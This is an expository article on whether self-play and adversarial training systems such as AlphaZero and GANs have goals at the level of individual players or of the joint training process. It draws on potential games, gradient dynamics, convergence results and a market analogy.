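# Whether self-play players have goals when their joint training process has none

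## What self-play and adversarial training are, and what could have a goal in them

Self-play and adversarial training are machine learning methods in which systems improve by competing with one another. In self-play, a program plays a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. Adversarial training pairs systems with opposed tasks. Its best-known form is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Self-play has produced programs that surpass human experts at Go, chess, poker and video games (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

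Each party to such training, called a player, has its own measure of success. People readily say that a chess program wants to win, or that an image generator is trying to fool its opponent. With a single network, this way of talking has some basis, since the whole training procedure works to lower one number. With several players, the procedure as a whole may not lower any number, even though each player's part of it does. Do goals then belong to the players, to the system they form, to both or to neither?

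### Losses, gradients and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, a programmer chooses a loss: a number that comes out low when the network's outputs are good and high when they are bad. The gradient of the loss records how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. A gradient update moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the update is

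θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Training repeats this step many thousands of times. If the training examples stay the same, L assigns a fixed value to each setting of the parameters, and the updates move the parameters toward lower values of L.

A network that plays a game also needs a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the network observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Some authors maximize a reward, payoff or profit, while others minimize a loss, which is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

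### A board game: AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A single network serves both sides of the board. Given a position, it outputs a set of move probabilities p, which is its policy, and a number v, its estimate of the final result. A search procedure then explores simulated continuations, favouring moves that look probable and valuable and that it has not yet explored much, and returns improved move probabilities π. The program plays whole games against itself in this way. At the end of each game the rules supply a result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Gradient updates then lower

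l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² grows as the network's predicted result gets further from the actual one, and −π·log p grows as its move probabilities differ more from those of the search. The remaining term keeps the parameters small. New games replace old ones in a queue of training data, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, and the cycle repeats. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

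No term in this loss rewards winning, and a network can lower it by correctly predicting its own defeats. Training favors winning through the search, which prefers moves with high estimated results and so gives the network better moves to copy. Each update also changes the games that AlphaZero plays next, and so the data used to compute the next loss. The same network weights can therefore have a different loss later in training, even though the formula stays the same.

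Self-play produced enormous gains in chess, but it can fail to make progress in rock-paper-scissors. The simplest kind trains each new version of a player against only the latest version. A player that always chooses rock gives way to one that always chooses paper, then to one that always chooses scissors, then to rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but after three rounds training is back where it began. Zhang and colleagues trace such cycles to non-transitive games, in which A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. One remedy is to draw opponents from all the earlier versions.

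*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with search, found no accepted definition of "self-play" and found that researchers use the word even for single-player problems. For questions about goals, the relevant sense is the one in which a player faces an opponent that is a copy or an earlier version of itself.

### An image generator: the GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Its generator, G, turns random noise into an image. Its discriminator, D, receives an image and outputs the probability that the image came from the real data. Both players' losses come from one quantity:

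V = E[log D(real image)] + E[log(1 − D(G(noise)))],

where E stands for an average. V is high when the discriminator labels both kinds of image correctly. Training alternates between updates to D that raise V and updates to G that lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: competition improves both until nobody can tell the forgeries from genuine notes. In the ideal case the game settles where the generated images have exactly the distribution of the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. With actual neural networks, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the classical guarantees of convergence to that point do not hold.

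Each player's loss depends on both players' parameters, but each player updates only its own, so Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes the arrangement as a game rather than an optimization problem. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, there is a single quantity V that one player's updates push up and the other's push down. Practitioners often replace the generator's loss, because in the original game its gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls when the discriminator confidently rejects every fake. The new loss falls as the discriminator assigns fakes a higher probability of being real. The resulting game is no longer zero-sum, and no single value function describes it. Goodfellow adds that the discriminator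 can also be seen as a teacher, since the generator learns from its judgements how to improve.

### Losses for the players, none for the whole

*Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) isolates the difficulty in a game with two numbers. One player controls w₁ and has the profit w₁w₂, while the other controls w₂ and has the profit −w₁w₂. If each follows the gradient of its own profit, w₁ changes at the rate w₂, and w₂ changes at the rate −w₁. Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves through (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) back to (1, 0), and with very small steps it keeps circling forever.

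No function of the two numbers can rise throughout this process, because the process returns to where it started. Yet at every moment each player's gradient points towards a gain. The predicted gains, w₂² for one player and w₁² for the other, add up to a positive number, even though the two profits always sum to zero. Each prediction would be correct if the opponent stood still, but the opponent is always changing its number too.

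Balduzzi and colleagues prove results about a class of games in which every interaction between two players is zero-sum. The class includes some GANs and the self-play of populations of programs, and they liken its players to firms in a market. They conclude that, in general, such a game optimizes no single function. Some other games do. For instance, if both players in the example had the profit w₁w₂, their joint updates would climb w₁w₂. A function whose gradient gives every player's update at once is called a potential, and it exists only when the players' effects on each other's gradients are symmetric. The lack of a potential is a fact about the joint updates, and whether it also means that a goal is missing depends on what a goal is and what is supposed to have it.

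### Four candidates

Statements such as "the system wants to win" run together four different things:

- the updating process of one player, which repeatedly changes that player's parameters to lower its loss;
- the trained player, the fixed network that remains when training stops;
- the joint training process, which is all the players' updates taken together;
- a group of trained players acting together, such as a team of finished game-playing networks.

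Agent-level attribution means ascribing a goal to an individual player, either to its updating process or to the finished network. System-level attribution means ascribing a goal to the players together or to the joint training process. Ascribing a goal can be correct for one of these four and incorrect for another.

An updating process can have a goal that the trained player lacks. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. By that standard they count the reinforcement-learning process as an agent but, in general, not the policy it produces, because the finished policy is frozen. DeepMind ran one algorithm on chess and on Go and obtained a strong player of each, yet a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Poor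 play at Go may show only a lack of skill, so a cleaner case keeps the skill and changes the consequences. Suppose that giving checkmate now lost the game. Retraining would produce a player that avoids checkmate, while the frozen network would go on steering towards it. (AlphaZero's search scores finished games by the rules, so it would adapt in part if someone supplied the new ones. The network alone would not.)

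In the circling game, each player's updating process moves toward higher profit for that player, but the joint training process doesn't steadily increase any quantity. A circling process can still produce a program that has a goal. Suppose a training run for a board game rotates forever among three styles of play, each of which beats the one before. If someone stopped the run at any point and added a search like AlphaZero's, the resulting program would choose moves by their expected result, and so would play to win its current game.

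A joint training process, for its part, can head somewhere that one of its players' losses opposes. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if the discriminator is always the best possible one for the current generator, the quantity that the generator's updates lower becomes

−log 4 + 2·JSD(real, generated),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. Training then moves towards a perfect match with the real data, an aim that neither player's loss states. For the discriminator a perfect match is the worst outcome, since its best answer to every image is then no better than a coin toss. The proof needs networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, conditions that practical training does not meet.

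For groups of players, the clearest example comes from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which analyses actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its payoff depends only on accuracy. The actor chooses an action, and its payoff is the critic's prediction rather than the reward. Neither maximizes reward. But if the chances of reward change, an accurate critic changes its predictions and the actor changes its choice, so the pair behaves exactly as one reward-maximizing agent would. On this account, a group is a collective agent if its joint behaviour fits such a description well. The models behind this result describe players already in equilibrium. They do not naturally cover learning, especially learning that cycles, so showing that the group has a goal does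 not show that the joint training process has one.

Members with the same goal can also fail to form a collective agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate players can get stuck at 0, where neither gains by switching alone. Treating the pair as one agent would then predict the wrong behaviour.

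### Three tests of having a goal

Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations of agents, from cybernetics to economics, and something can satisfy some of them but not others. Arguments about self-play players mostly depend on three tests.

By one test, a thing has a goal if we can correctly predict what it does by treating it as pursuing that goal. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", and Jørgensen and colleagues apply this test to groups. The prediction has to rule out some behaviour. Any behaviour fits an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so ascribing indifference to an agent predicts nothing. Under this test, a chess program has the goal of winning if we can correctly predict its moves by assuming it plays to win, including in positions it has not met before.

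Another test for whether a thing has a goal is whether some process selected or shaped it to achieve that goal. A thermostat passes because its designers chose its mechanism to keep rooms at a set temperature, while a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, an example from Kenton and colleagues, has no such history. For a trained player, the relevant history is the series of updates that produced its parameters, so the test depends on which effects of the player's behaviour those updates favoured.

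The remaining test is internal. A thing has a goal if it contains a representation of the goal and that representation guides what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a corresponding distinction between behavioural methods, which infer goals from behaviour, and mechanistic ones, which probe a model's internal states for them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses both, because a system with other internal objectives may still behave well when good behaviour happens to serve them. A network doesn't pass the test just by containing information about an outcome, since it may not use that information. AlphaZero's estimate v is a simple candidate because it represents the expected result of the game and the search uses it to choose each move.

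## When joint training follows a single objective and when it does not

Attributing a goal to the system as a whole is simplest when joint training climbs a single function, because that function is an obvious candidate for the goal. Calculus provides an exact test for whether such a function exists.

Suppose that one player controls a number x and another controls y. Training changes x at the rate u and y at the rate v, and both rates can depend on both numbers. A potential Φ(x, y) must have slope u in the x direction and slope v in the y direction, so ∂u/∂y and ∂v/∂x are the same second derivative of Φ worked out in two orders, and for smooth functions the order makes no difference. A potential therefore requires

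∂u/∂y = ∂v/∂x.

For joint training to follow a single objective, a small change in y must affect x's update as much as the same change in x affects y's update. Each network has many parameters, so the derivatives that measure these effects form a square matrix, the Jacobian, with a row and a column for every parameter. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) defines a potential game as one whose Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j always equals the entry in row j and column i. This condition is also sufficient if the parameters can take any real values.

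Symmetry can fail merely because the players measure profit in different units. If x's profit is xy and y's profit is 3xy, the cross-derivatives are 1 and 3, yet both players push xy upwards. *Generalized potential games* (2019) covers such cases by allowing each player's loss its own positive multiplier. Positive multipliers cannot make cross-derivatives of opposite sign equal, though, and competition produces opposite signs. If x lowers a function f while y raises it, then u = −∂f/∂x and v = ∂f/∂y, so the cross-derivatives are −∂²f/∂x∂y and +∂²f/∂x∂y. These are equal only if both are zero, in which case f is the sum of a function of x and a function of y. A two-player zero-sum game therefore has a potential only if neither player's parameters ever affect the other's gradient.

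Knowing that each player follows the gradient of its own loss or profit is not enough to tell whether the joint process has an objective. In *Smooth Markets*, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any continuous motion of a set of parameters, including motion that loops, is the joint update of some game with smooth profits. One way to build such a game is to make every parameter a separate player and give it a profit whose slope in that parameter equals the parameter's desired speed.

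Most games lie somewhere between full symmetry and its opposite. Letcher and colleagues split every Jacobian into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which mirror-image entries have opposite signs. They call a game Hamiltonian if only the antisymmetric part is present. Although every Jacobian splits this way, *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) shows that some games' updates are not the sum of the updates of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. Joint training therefore cannot always be separated into pursuing an objective and circling.

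### The game xy

Let f(x, y) = xy, with x lowering f and y raising it. The updates are u = −y and v = x, which is the circling game of the previous section with the roles exchanged. The cross-derivatives are −1 and +1, so there is no potential. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the pair never gets nearer to the origin, the game's only Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues liken the constant quantity ½(x² + y²) to the conserved energy of a closed physical system.

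A computer takes steps of a finite size η, and this makes matters worse. One step moves the pair from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

*Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) derives the same factor for one component of a simple GAN. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so the circle becomes an outward spiral. The distance now rises at every step, but it would be odd to call increasing it the pair's goal, because neither player's loss rewards it and, over a fixed stretch of training, the growth shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller.

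The outcome also depends on the order and the direction of the steps. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, review the standard variants. If the players take turns, the pair cycles without spiralling out. If both move at once with fixed step sizes α and β, the pair diverges even when α and β differ. Shugart and Altschuler then show that the same game converges if some of the steps go backwards. In the simplest version, x takes a normal step of size h while y takes a backward one, and on the next turn they swap. For the game xy, this means that both players lower xy and then both raise it. The effects largely cancel, and what remains after the two steps is

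(x, y) → (1 − h²)(x, y).

With h = 0.1, a hundred steps shrink the squared distance to about 37 percent of its starting value, whereas ordinary training would have multiplied it by 2.7. Each pair of steps equals one step of gradient descent on ½(x² + y²), so over pairs of steps the process has a single objective. This requires each player to move against its own interest on half its turns. The players' losses are the same as in ordinary training, so whether joint training follows one function depends on the update rule as well as on the losses.

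If both players try to increase xy instead, the updates become u = y and v = x, with xy as their potential. From (1, 1), each step of size 0.1 multiplies both numbers by 1.1, and after a hundred steps they are near 13,800. A single objective therefore doesn't guarantee a stable result. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with a version in which each player's objective also includes a small penalty on the square of its own number. The origin is then a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by moving alone. But both gain by moving together in the direction (1, 1), and when training starts at (1, 1), both numbers grow without limit.

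A potential also doesn't have to measure any player's benefit. Suppose one player controls x and has profit x − 2y, while the other controls y and has profit y − 2x. Each gains one unit by raising its own number by one, and loses two when the other does the same. The joint update is always (1, 1), which is the gradient of x + y, so the process has x + y as a potential and climbs it forever. Both players' profits fall at a steady rate as it does so, which means that if the potential is the system's goal, pursuing it leaves each player worse off by its own measure.

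### Self-play with one network

In self-play the opponent is a copy, so one set of parameters w describes the process. Let P(w, v) be the average payoff to a network with parameters w against one with parameters v. In a symmetric zero-sum game P(w, v) = −P(v, w), so a network's average payoff against itself is zero. In the basic form of self-play, each training step freezes a copy of the current network and moves the live network's parameters in the direction that most increases its payoff against that copy. The copy has to be frozen because if both networks changed together, the payoff would stay at zero and there would be no gradient to follow.

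Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, distinguish two pure kinds of payoff. In a transitive game every network has a skill rating s, and the payoff is the difference in skill:

P(w, v) = s(w) − s(v).

The frozen copy's rating is a constant, so the update is ∇s(w), the gradient of skill. Self-play performs gradient ascent on s, even though the network's average score against itself is zero throughout training. The test for zero-sum games allowed for this exception, in which the payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on w and a part that depends only on v, so the same change to the network brings the greatest improvement against every opponent.

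Chess ratings follow a slightly different rule, the Elo model, in which the probability p of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in skill. The update is still in the direction of ∇s, but its size is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 against an equal and about 0.01 against an opponent that the network beats 99 percent of the time, so the learning signal from the weaker opponent is about 25 times smaller. A fixed opponent and a copy of the network both define the same objective here, but self-play is the better way to maximize it because the copy is always an equal.

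In a cyclic game, wins against some opponents always come with losses against others. The basic example is

P(w, v) = wᵀAv,

where A is an antisymmetric matrix. With v frozen, the gradient in w is Av, and since v is a copy of w the update is Aw. Antisymmetry makes wᵀAw zero, so the update is always at right angles to w, and the parameters rotate about the origin. With two parameters and the payoff w₁v₂ − w₂v₁, the first parameter changes at the rate w₂ and the second at the rate −w₁. These are the equations of the two-player circling game, with the two parameters of one network in place of the two players.

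Each new version beats the one just before it. After a quarter of a turn, the network beats its starting version by the widest margin it will ever reach. After half a turn it ties with that version, and after three quarters it loses by the same margin. There is only one set of parameters, so the player's updating process and the joint training process are the same, and the missing objective cannot be due to two players being trained toward different ends. At each moment the network has a temporary objective, to beat its latest copy, and every update replaces it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues write that self-play "poses and masters a sequence of objectives".

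Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove that the payoff of any game in this class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and *A-PSRO* (2023) reports that real games typically have both, so gradient-based training often stalls in the cycles. How much the cyclic part harms training depends on how it combines with skill. Suppose that skill is b·w₁, where b is positive, and add the cyclic payoff from above. The updates to w₁ and w₂ become w₂ + b and −w₁. Without the cyclic part, w₁ would rise forever, but now a network that starts at the origin circles the point (0, −b). Its skill rises and falls as b²·sin t, even though a higher w₁ always means more skill.

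In other cases, training still increases skill despite the rotation. If skill is highest at the origin and falls off equally in all directions, the rotation moves the network along lines of equal skill, so the network spirals in towards the origin. The success of self-play in chess and Go suggests that the transitive part dominates in those games, at least over the range of skill that training passes through. This inference is weaker for AlphaZero, because its updates train the network to copy the results of a search and do not follow the gradient of a payoff.

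When no single network is best, designers can still look for improvement in a population of networks. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues measure how a population performs against another when each side plays its best mixture of members. This measure never falls when a population gains members. Their algorithm trains each strong member against the members it already beats or ties with, then adds the results to the population. They tested it on Colonel Blotto, in which two players spread ten coins over three areas and the higher bid takes each area, and on a smooth variant of that game. With equal training effort, the new method's populations outperformed those of the alternatives, and the final network from plain self-play did worst. These results show progress in the population as a whole, but in a cyclic game there is no general answer to whether an individual member has improved.

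### When one player learns faster

Nothing so far has allowed one player to adapt completely before the other moves. If y always settles at its best value between x's steps, x faces a single function,

φ(x) = the maximum of f(x, y) over y,

and gradient updates to x descend it. Take f = xy − y²/2. For a given x, the slope in y is x − y, so y's best value is x. Putting y = x into f gives φ(x) = x² − x²/2 = x²/2. The slope of f in x is y, which now equals x and is also the slope of φ. So x heads straight for zero, as if y were not there.

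In practice, the faster player is faster by only a finite factor. If y moves τ times as fast as x, the updates are −y and τ(x − y). The pair spirals in towards the origin when τ is below 4, and approaches it without rotating when τ is 4 or more. As τ grows, x's motion gets closer to descent on φ, but the pair has no potential at any finite τ because the cross-derivatives, −1 and τ, differ. The objective φ describes x's motion once y has caught up, and it can rise before then. For example, if x starts at 0 and y at 1, x first moves away from zero, which increases φ.

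Making y faster helps here because y has a best value. In the plain game xy, y can raise xy without limit whenever x is not zero, so φ does not exist. This is why unequal speeds do not help in Shugart and Altschuler's analysis of that game. It also matters which player is faster. In the game xy − y²/2, a fast x could lower f without limit whenever y is not zero, so y would have no corresponding function to climb.

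*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) extends this picture to games with many parameters and complicated losses. At equal speeds, training can settle at points that are neither Nash equilibria nor solutions of the problem in which one player moves and the other responds. Earlier work had shown that these spurious points become unstable as the speed ratio goes to infinity, and Fiez and Ratliff prove that a finite ratio is enough. Each well-behaved resting point has a threshold, and the point is stable at all ratios above it if and only if it is a strict local minmax. At such a point, y is at a local best response, and x is at a local minimum of f once y's response is taken into account. So fast-and-slow training comes to rest at the same points as training on a single objective, even though it may not descend that objective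 along the way. The result covers only training that has already come close to such a point.

The players' relative learning speeds matter much less when the game has a potential. If training multiplies each component of the potential's gradient by its own positive rate, every component still helps raise the potential. Without a potential, the ratio of speeds can change the outcome. *Smooth Markets* (Balduzzi et al.) describes a game in which two players each control one number. The first player's profit depends on both numbers, while the second's depends only on its own, which it returns to zero. Both settle down when they learn at equal speeds. When the second learns at an eighth of the first's speed, the first becomes so sensitive to noise that it keeps leaving the equilibrium.

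### GANs and the perfect discriminator

A GAN with a perfect discriminator is the same construction on a larger scale. The generator is the slow player, the discriminator is the fast one, and φ is the maximum of V over all discriminators. Goodfellow and colleagues find this maximum one image at a time. If an image has probability a in the real data and b in the generator's output, its contribution to V is a·log D + b·log(1 − D), which is largest at

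D = a/(a + b).

Substituting this back into V gives the formula in the previous section, −log 4 + 2·JSD. For example, suppose there are only two possible images, the real data contains both equally often, and the generator produces only the first. The best discriminator then gives the first image a probability of 1/3 of being real and the second a probability of 1, so V is about −0.95 and JSD is about 0.22. If the generator instead produces the first image three times as often as the second, JSD drops to about 0.03, and it reaches zero when the generator produces both equally often.

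Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each update of the generator, so the generator did not train against a perfect discriminator. Training the discriminator to completion every time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would lead it to memorise examples. Their convergence proof also assumes that updates change the generated distribution directly, whereas training changes the parameters of a network that produces it. For ordinary GAN training, the divergence result therefore shows where an ideal process would end, but not whether an actual run reduces the divergence on the way.

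Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested this with artificial data that lay along a line in a high-dimensional space. The generator could also produce only points along a line. In one demonstration, its line started parallel to the real one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions that do not overlap is the same however far apart they are, so descent on the divergence would not have shown the generator which way to move. The GAN still moved its line onto the real one. A better discriminator did not bring training closer to the ideal either, as a hundred discriminator updates per generator update gave worse results than one, five or ten. Fedus and colleagues used the replacement generator loss that practitioners prefer, which limits what the experiment shows about the original zero-sum game. The Jensen–Shannon formula does not strictly apply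 to that loss, so it does not strictly describe the GANs that people usually train.

Two years later, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in real networks. They trained GANs with two different losses on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the best point of each run. Real eigenvalues correspond to moving straight toward or away from the point, and imaginary parts correspond to rotation. If training followed a potential, the Jacobian would be symmetric and have only real eigenvalues, so an imaginary part is direct evidence against a potential. The trained networks had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, which shows that the circling in the game xy also occurs outside toy examples.

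They also examined each player's own loss at these points. The generator was always at a saddle point, where some directions lead down, rather than at a minimum. It could therefore have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. But the discriminator also changes, and its response turns the downhill direction into an uphill one. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that spins fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off. Most, but not all, of the end points were stable in this sense. The generators produced good images either way, even though the networks had reached neither the minimum of a common objective nor a Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues note that without a common objective there is no single number to track, and that the losses of the generator and discriminator are poor guides to image quality.

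### What recent work has established about convergence

The standard test case for convergence is the Dirac-GAN, introduced in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018). Its generator always outputs one number, θ, the real data are always 0, and the discriminator multiplies its input by ψ to score it. Near the equilibrium, θ and ψ behave like x and y in the game xy, and training without extra terms fails to converge. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), the basic GAN also orbits the equilibrium. Averaging the generator's parameters over time makes the orbit smaller but doesn't shrink it to the equilibrium. Adding a loss term that pulls the generator towards its own running average does, and the paper proves convergence from nearby starting points.

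The most thorough recent treatment of practical GANs is *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). It uses a "relativistic" loss, under which the discriminator judges each fake against a real image, and proves that gradient training on this loss does not always converge. It adds a penalty on how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input. The penalty flattens the discriminator, so once the generator matches the data, no gradient pushes it away again. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is a multiple of ψ², so it has the same effect as the term −y²/2 in the fast-player example, and the pair spirals in even though the training has no potential.

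Huang and colleagues prove that a penalty on either the real images or the fakes is enough for convergence near the solution. But in their experiment on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, training with the penalty on real images alone diverged early, and changing the penalty's strength by a factor of a thousand did not help. New networks are far from the solution, and a discriminator that is smooth on real images can still be very steep on fakes. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds, while the classic GAN loss with the same penalties produced 693. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) lists this work among the remedies but still describes divergence as a common problem in GAN training.

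For simpler classes of game, some methods have guarantees that hold from any starting point. One example is Shugart and Altschuler's backward steps. Another is anchoring, in which every update also pulls the parameters slightly back towards their starting values. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (2026) proves that, with anchoring, the squared size of the joint gradient falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. This bound applies to the final parameters. Many older guarantees covered only the average of the parameters over a whole run, and averaging the parameters of different networks may not produce a network that works.

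Exact descriptions of a whole training run, not just its end, are still rare. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) gives one for a simplified GAN with very many dimensions and a quadratic discriminator. In that model, training depends only on the second moments of the data (averages of squares and products), so two different distributions with the same effective second moments produce the same training run. The generator can therefore converge perfectly and still produce a distribution that differs from the real one.

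## The view that players have goals and the whole has none, as in a market

In a market, every firm tries to make a profit, but we don't need to suppose that the market itself is trying to do anything. If self-play and GANs are like markets, it is correct to attribute goals to the players and a mistake to attribute one to the whole system. It would also be unsurprising that the system lacks a potential, since its players pursue separate goals.

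### Firms that trade wins and losses

Balduzzi and colleagues give this analogy an exact form. In their smooth markets, each player is a firm i that controls its own parameters wᵢ and earns the profit

πᵢ = fᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ), where gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ = 0.

The term fᵢ depends only on the firm's own parameters. It can represent a natural resource that the firm exploits or a penalty that keeps its parameters small. Each gᵢⱼ is a payment between two firms, which is revenue when positive and a cost when negative. The payments follow double-entry bookkeeping, so one firm receives exactly what the other pays.

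A GAN fits this definition because whatever the generator gains, the discriminator loses. So does self-play among a population of programs for the strategy game StarCraft, where gᵢⱼ is the probability that program i beats program j, minus one half. If a program wins 70 percent of its games against another, it scores 0.2 and the other scores −0.2. Training a classifier on images that adversaries have altered to mislead it also fits, with the classifier playing against a separate adversary for each image.

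Such a market as a whole does not maximize total profit. Payments between firms cancel when their profits are added, leaving only Σfᵢ, so firms that maximized total profit would have to ignore one another. In the StarCraft case every fᵢ is zero, so total profit is zero whatever the programs do. The market does not maximize total revenue either, because firms that did so would have to ignore their costs.

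Firms that each follow the gradient of their own profit can move away from the highest total profit. Suppose firm 1 controls x and earns −½(x − 1)² + xy, while firm 2 controls y and earns −½y² − xy. Total profit reaches its maximum of 0 at x = 1 and y = 0. If training starts there, firm 2 can gain by lowering y, and firm 1 responds by lowering x. With small steps, they settle at x = ½ and y = −½, where firm 2 earns 1/8 and firm 1 loses 3/8, for a total of −1/4.

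Balduzzi and colleagues call an agent rational relative to an objective if it chooses actions because it forecasts that they will improve that objective. A firm makes its forecast from its gradient. In the circling game, the two firms' profits are w₁w₂ and −w₁w₂, so at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 they are 3 and −3. With a step size of 0.1, firm 1 raises w₁ to 3.1 and forecasts a gain of 0.1, while firm 2 lowers w₂ to 0.7 and forecasts a gain of 0.9. The forecast gains total 1, but when both firms move, their profits become 2.17 and −2.17, a loss of 0.83 for firm 1 and a gain of 0.83 for firm 2.

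Each forecast holds only if the other firm does not change what it does, so the two forecasts cannot be added. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore conclude that profit is not a meaningful quantity for the market as a whole.

### What the members reveal about the whole

A market without an objective can still be predictable. Balduzzi and colleagues call a collective "legible" with respect to a quantity if the total rises or falls as its members together forecast. They take the word from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how governments made their populations measurable.

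Profits are not legible in a smooth market, as the circling game shows, but forecasts of profit are. A firm that follows its gradient forecasts a gain proportional to the gradient's squared size. It can also work out the rate at which this forecast would grow or shrink if it alone moved, which depends on whether it has increasing or diminishing returns. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the total forecast changes at exactly the sum of these rates. The interactions between firms cancel in the sum because the two firms in each pair affect each other's gradients with opposite signs.

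In the circling game, each firm's profit is a straight-line function of its own number, so neither firm expects its forecast to change. The total forecast is proportional to w₁² + w₂² and stays constant while the pair circles. In the game with x and y, both firms have diminishing returns. Their total forecast shrinks to zero, and they come to rest. In both games, the firms' own returns are enough to predict whether they will circle or come to rest, without simulating the whole market.

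This leads to guarantees for training with very small steps. If every firm always has diminishing returns, training converges to a Nash equilibrium whatever the firms' relative learning rates. If returns diminish only when a firm's parameters are large, the parameters may never settle, but they stay within bounds. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the second case with two firms whose returns increase while their parameters are between −1 and 1 and diminish beyond that. Training spirals outward if it starts near the centre and inward if it starts far away, ending up on the same closed loop either way. The total forecast rises in one region and falls in another, so the market does not steadily maximize or minimize it.

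A game can also have a common objective without being legible from its players' expectations. In the previous section's game, where both players profit from w₁w₂ and pay a small penalty on their own numbers, joint training climbs a potential. Yet at the point (1, 1), each player expects its forecast to shrink, while the total forecast grows because each player's growth increases the other's gains. Predicting the game from the players' expectations would therefore get the direction wrong.

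### Drexler's claim about collectives

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that a collective of profit-maximizing agents is not rational, because its members do not optimize a shared objective. They cite Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is about a different kind of system. Drexler argues that advanced AI could consist of many specialized services instead of one general agent. Each service might behave like an agent, but the whole system would not be equivalent to an agent that maximizes a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

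The online discussion *Drexler on AI Risk* quotes Drexler's two reasons for this view. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents that interact can fail to reach even a Pareto optimal outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A single agent in control of everything would not pass up an improvement with no downside. The blog Thinking Complete (2019) adds that a system also differs in structure from a single agent, because its members can compete with or criticize each other.

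If players fail to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, their common benefit is not the goal of the whole, but the whole may still have another goal. The players with profits x − 2y and y − 2x make each other steadily worse off, yet their joint training has a potential.

The difficulty of adding utilities is more serious for a zero-sum GAN. If both players' utilities receive equal weight, the sum is always zero. If one player's utility receives more weight, the sum is a multiple of that player's utility, so it expresses only that player's aim.

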